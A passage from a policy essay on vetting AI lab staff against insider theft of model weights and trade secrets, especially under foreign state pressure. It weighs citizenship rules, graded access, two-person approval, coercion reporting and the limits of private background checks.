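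Faster citizenship would remove a legal barrier to clearance but give adjudicators no new information about the person. If Congress allowed citizenship after two years, adjudicators would have a shorter record of the person's life in the United States to examine, and relatives abroad would be just as exposed to pressure. Some Chinese researchers would also decline citizenship because they would lose their Chinese nationality. The proposal would work best if combined with a thorough investigation.

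Susan Zhang, an AI researcher, objects to treating people as suspects because of where they come from. Graded vetting partly addresses her objection, because everyone in a given job answers the same questions and a Chinese citizen who gives good answers can be cleared. But questions about foreign relatives will always take longer for people who have them.

Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, wants labs to fix basic security first. Linwei Ding's case supports this view, because better detection of uploads would have helped Google more than a better questionnaire. Basic security also protects against outside hackers, whom personnel rules cannot keep out. Labs can improve security and vetting at the same time, but if money or attention is short, controls on copying should come before interviews about people's families.

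### Records abroad, relatives and private powers

Vetting is weakest when the important facts are held in a country that won't share them. A lab can confirm a degree from Tsinghua University and read the applicant's papers, but it can't check with the Chinese police whether he has worked for them. Lyons points out that an American company has no way to know whether a new employee is also paid by a program connected to the Chinese military.

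He proposes creating a public register of organizations and companies that receive foreign state support, and making it a crime to knowingly take money from designated espionage organizations. Both measures might help a lab confront an employee once it had discovered payments to them, but neither would reveal payments that everyone involved kept secret.

When a new researcher's history is uncertain, the lab can limit its risk by starting her on work that needs only light checks, then giving her more access to the model weights after observing her behavior for several years. An intelligence service could wait for the promotion, but the delay would make a short operation much harder. It would also keep an honest researcher off the best projects for several years.

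Threats against relatives are harder to screen for, because an employee may be honest when the lab vets her and be threatened later. Lyons says Chinese nationals are often the first victims of China's system, which coerces them through legal compulsion, family pressure and exit bans. A lab that asked careful questions would learn which employees have close relatives in China, but that could be hundreds of people, almost none of whom will ever be threatened.

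Two-person approval offers some protection because a frightened employee could not copy the weights alone. If one custodian in 500 were willing to steal and the lab paired custodians at random, both members would be willing in only about one pair in 250,000. The real risk would be higher, because an intelligence service could target both people or help one deceive the other. The second person must also understand the operation well enough to know when to refuse it.

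Lyons wants researchers under pressure to be able to report the coercion and cooperate in return for protection instead of prosecution, and he would offer some informants immigration benefits. A lab could promise not to dismiss anyone who came forward. Some people would still stay silent because neither the lab nor the American government could do much to protect their relatives in China.

A private employer also has weaker means of getting the truth. Lying on the government's SF-86 is a federal crime, while someone who lies on a private version mainly risks losing the job. A lab cannot search intelligence files or compel a bank to produce records. Constantin reports that Anthropic says it uses strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring, but outsiders can't tell how well these work. Even with its greater powers, the government took years to expose Aldrich Ames and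 Robert Hanssen, so a lab should not rely on a favorable vetting report as its main defense.

Grading people by their access to weights also misses much of what they know. A RAND report on protecting the techniques behind AI progress explains that they are far harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's expertise. The SL5 draft would restrict what weight custodians can do after they leave, but California bans most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. A lab there can forbid a departing researcher to take documents or disclose trade secrets, but it generally can't stop her from taking a job in Beijing.
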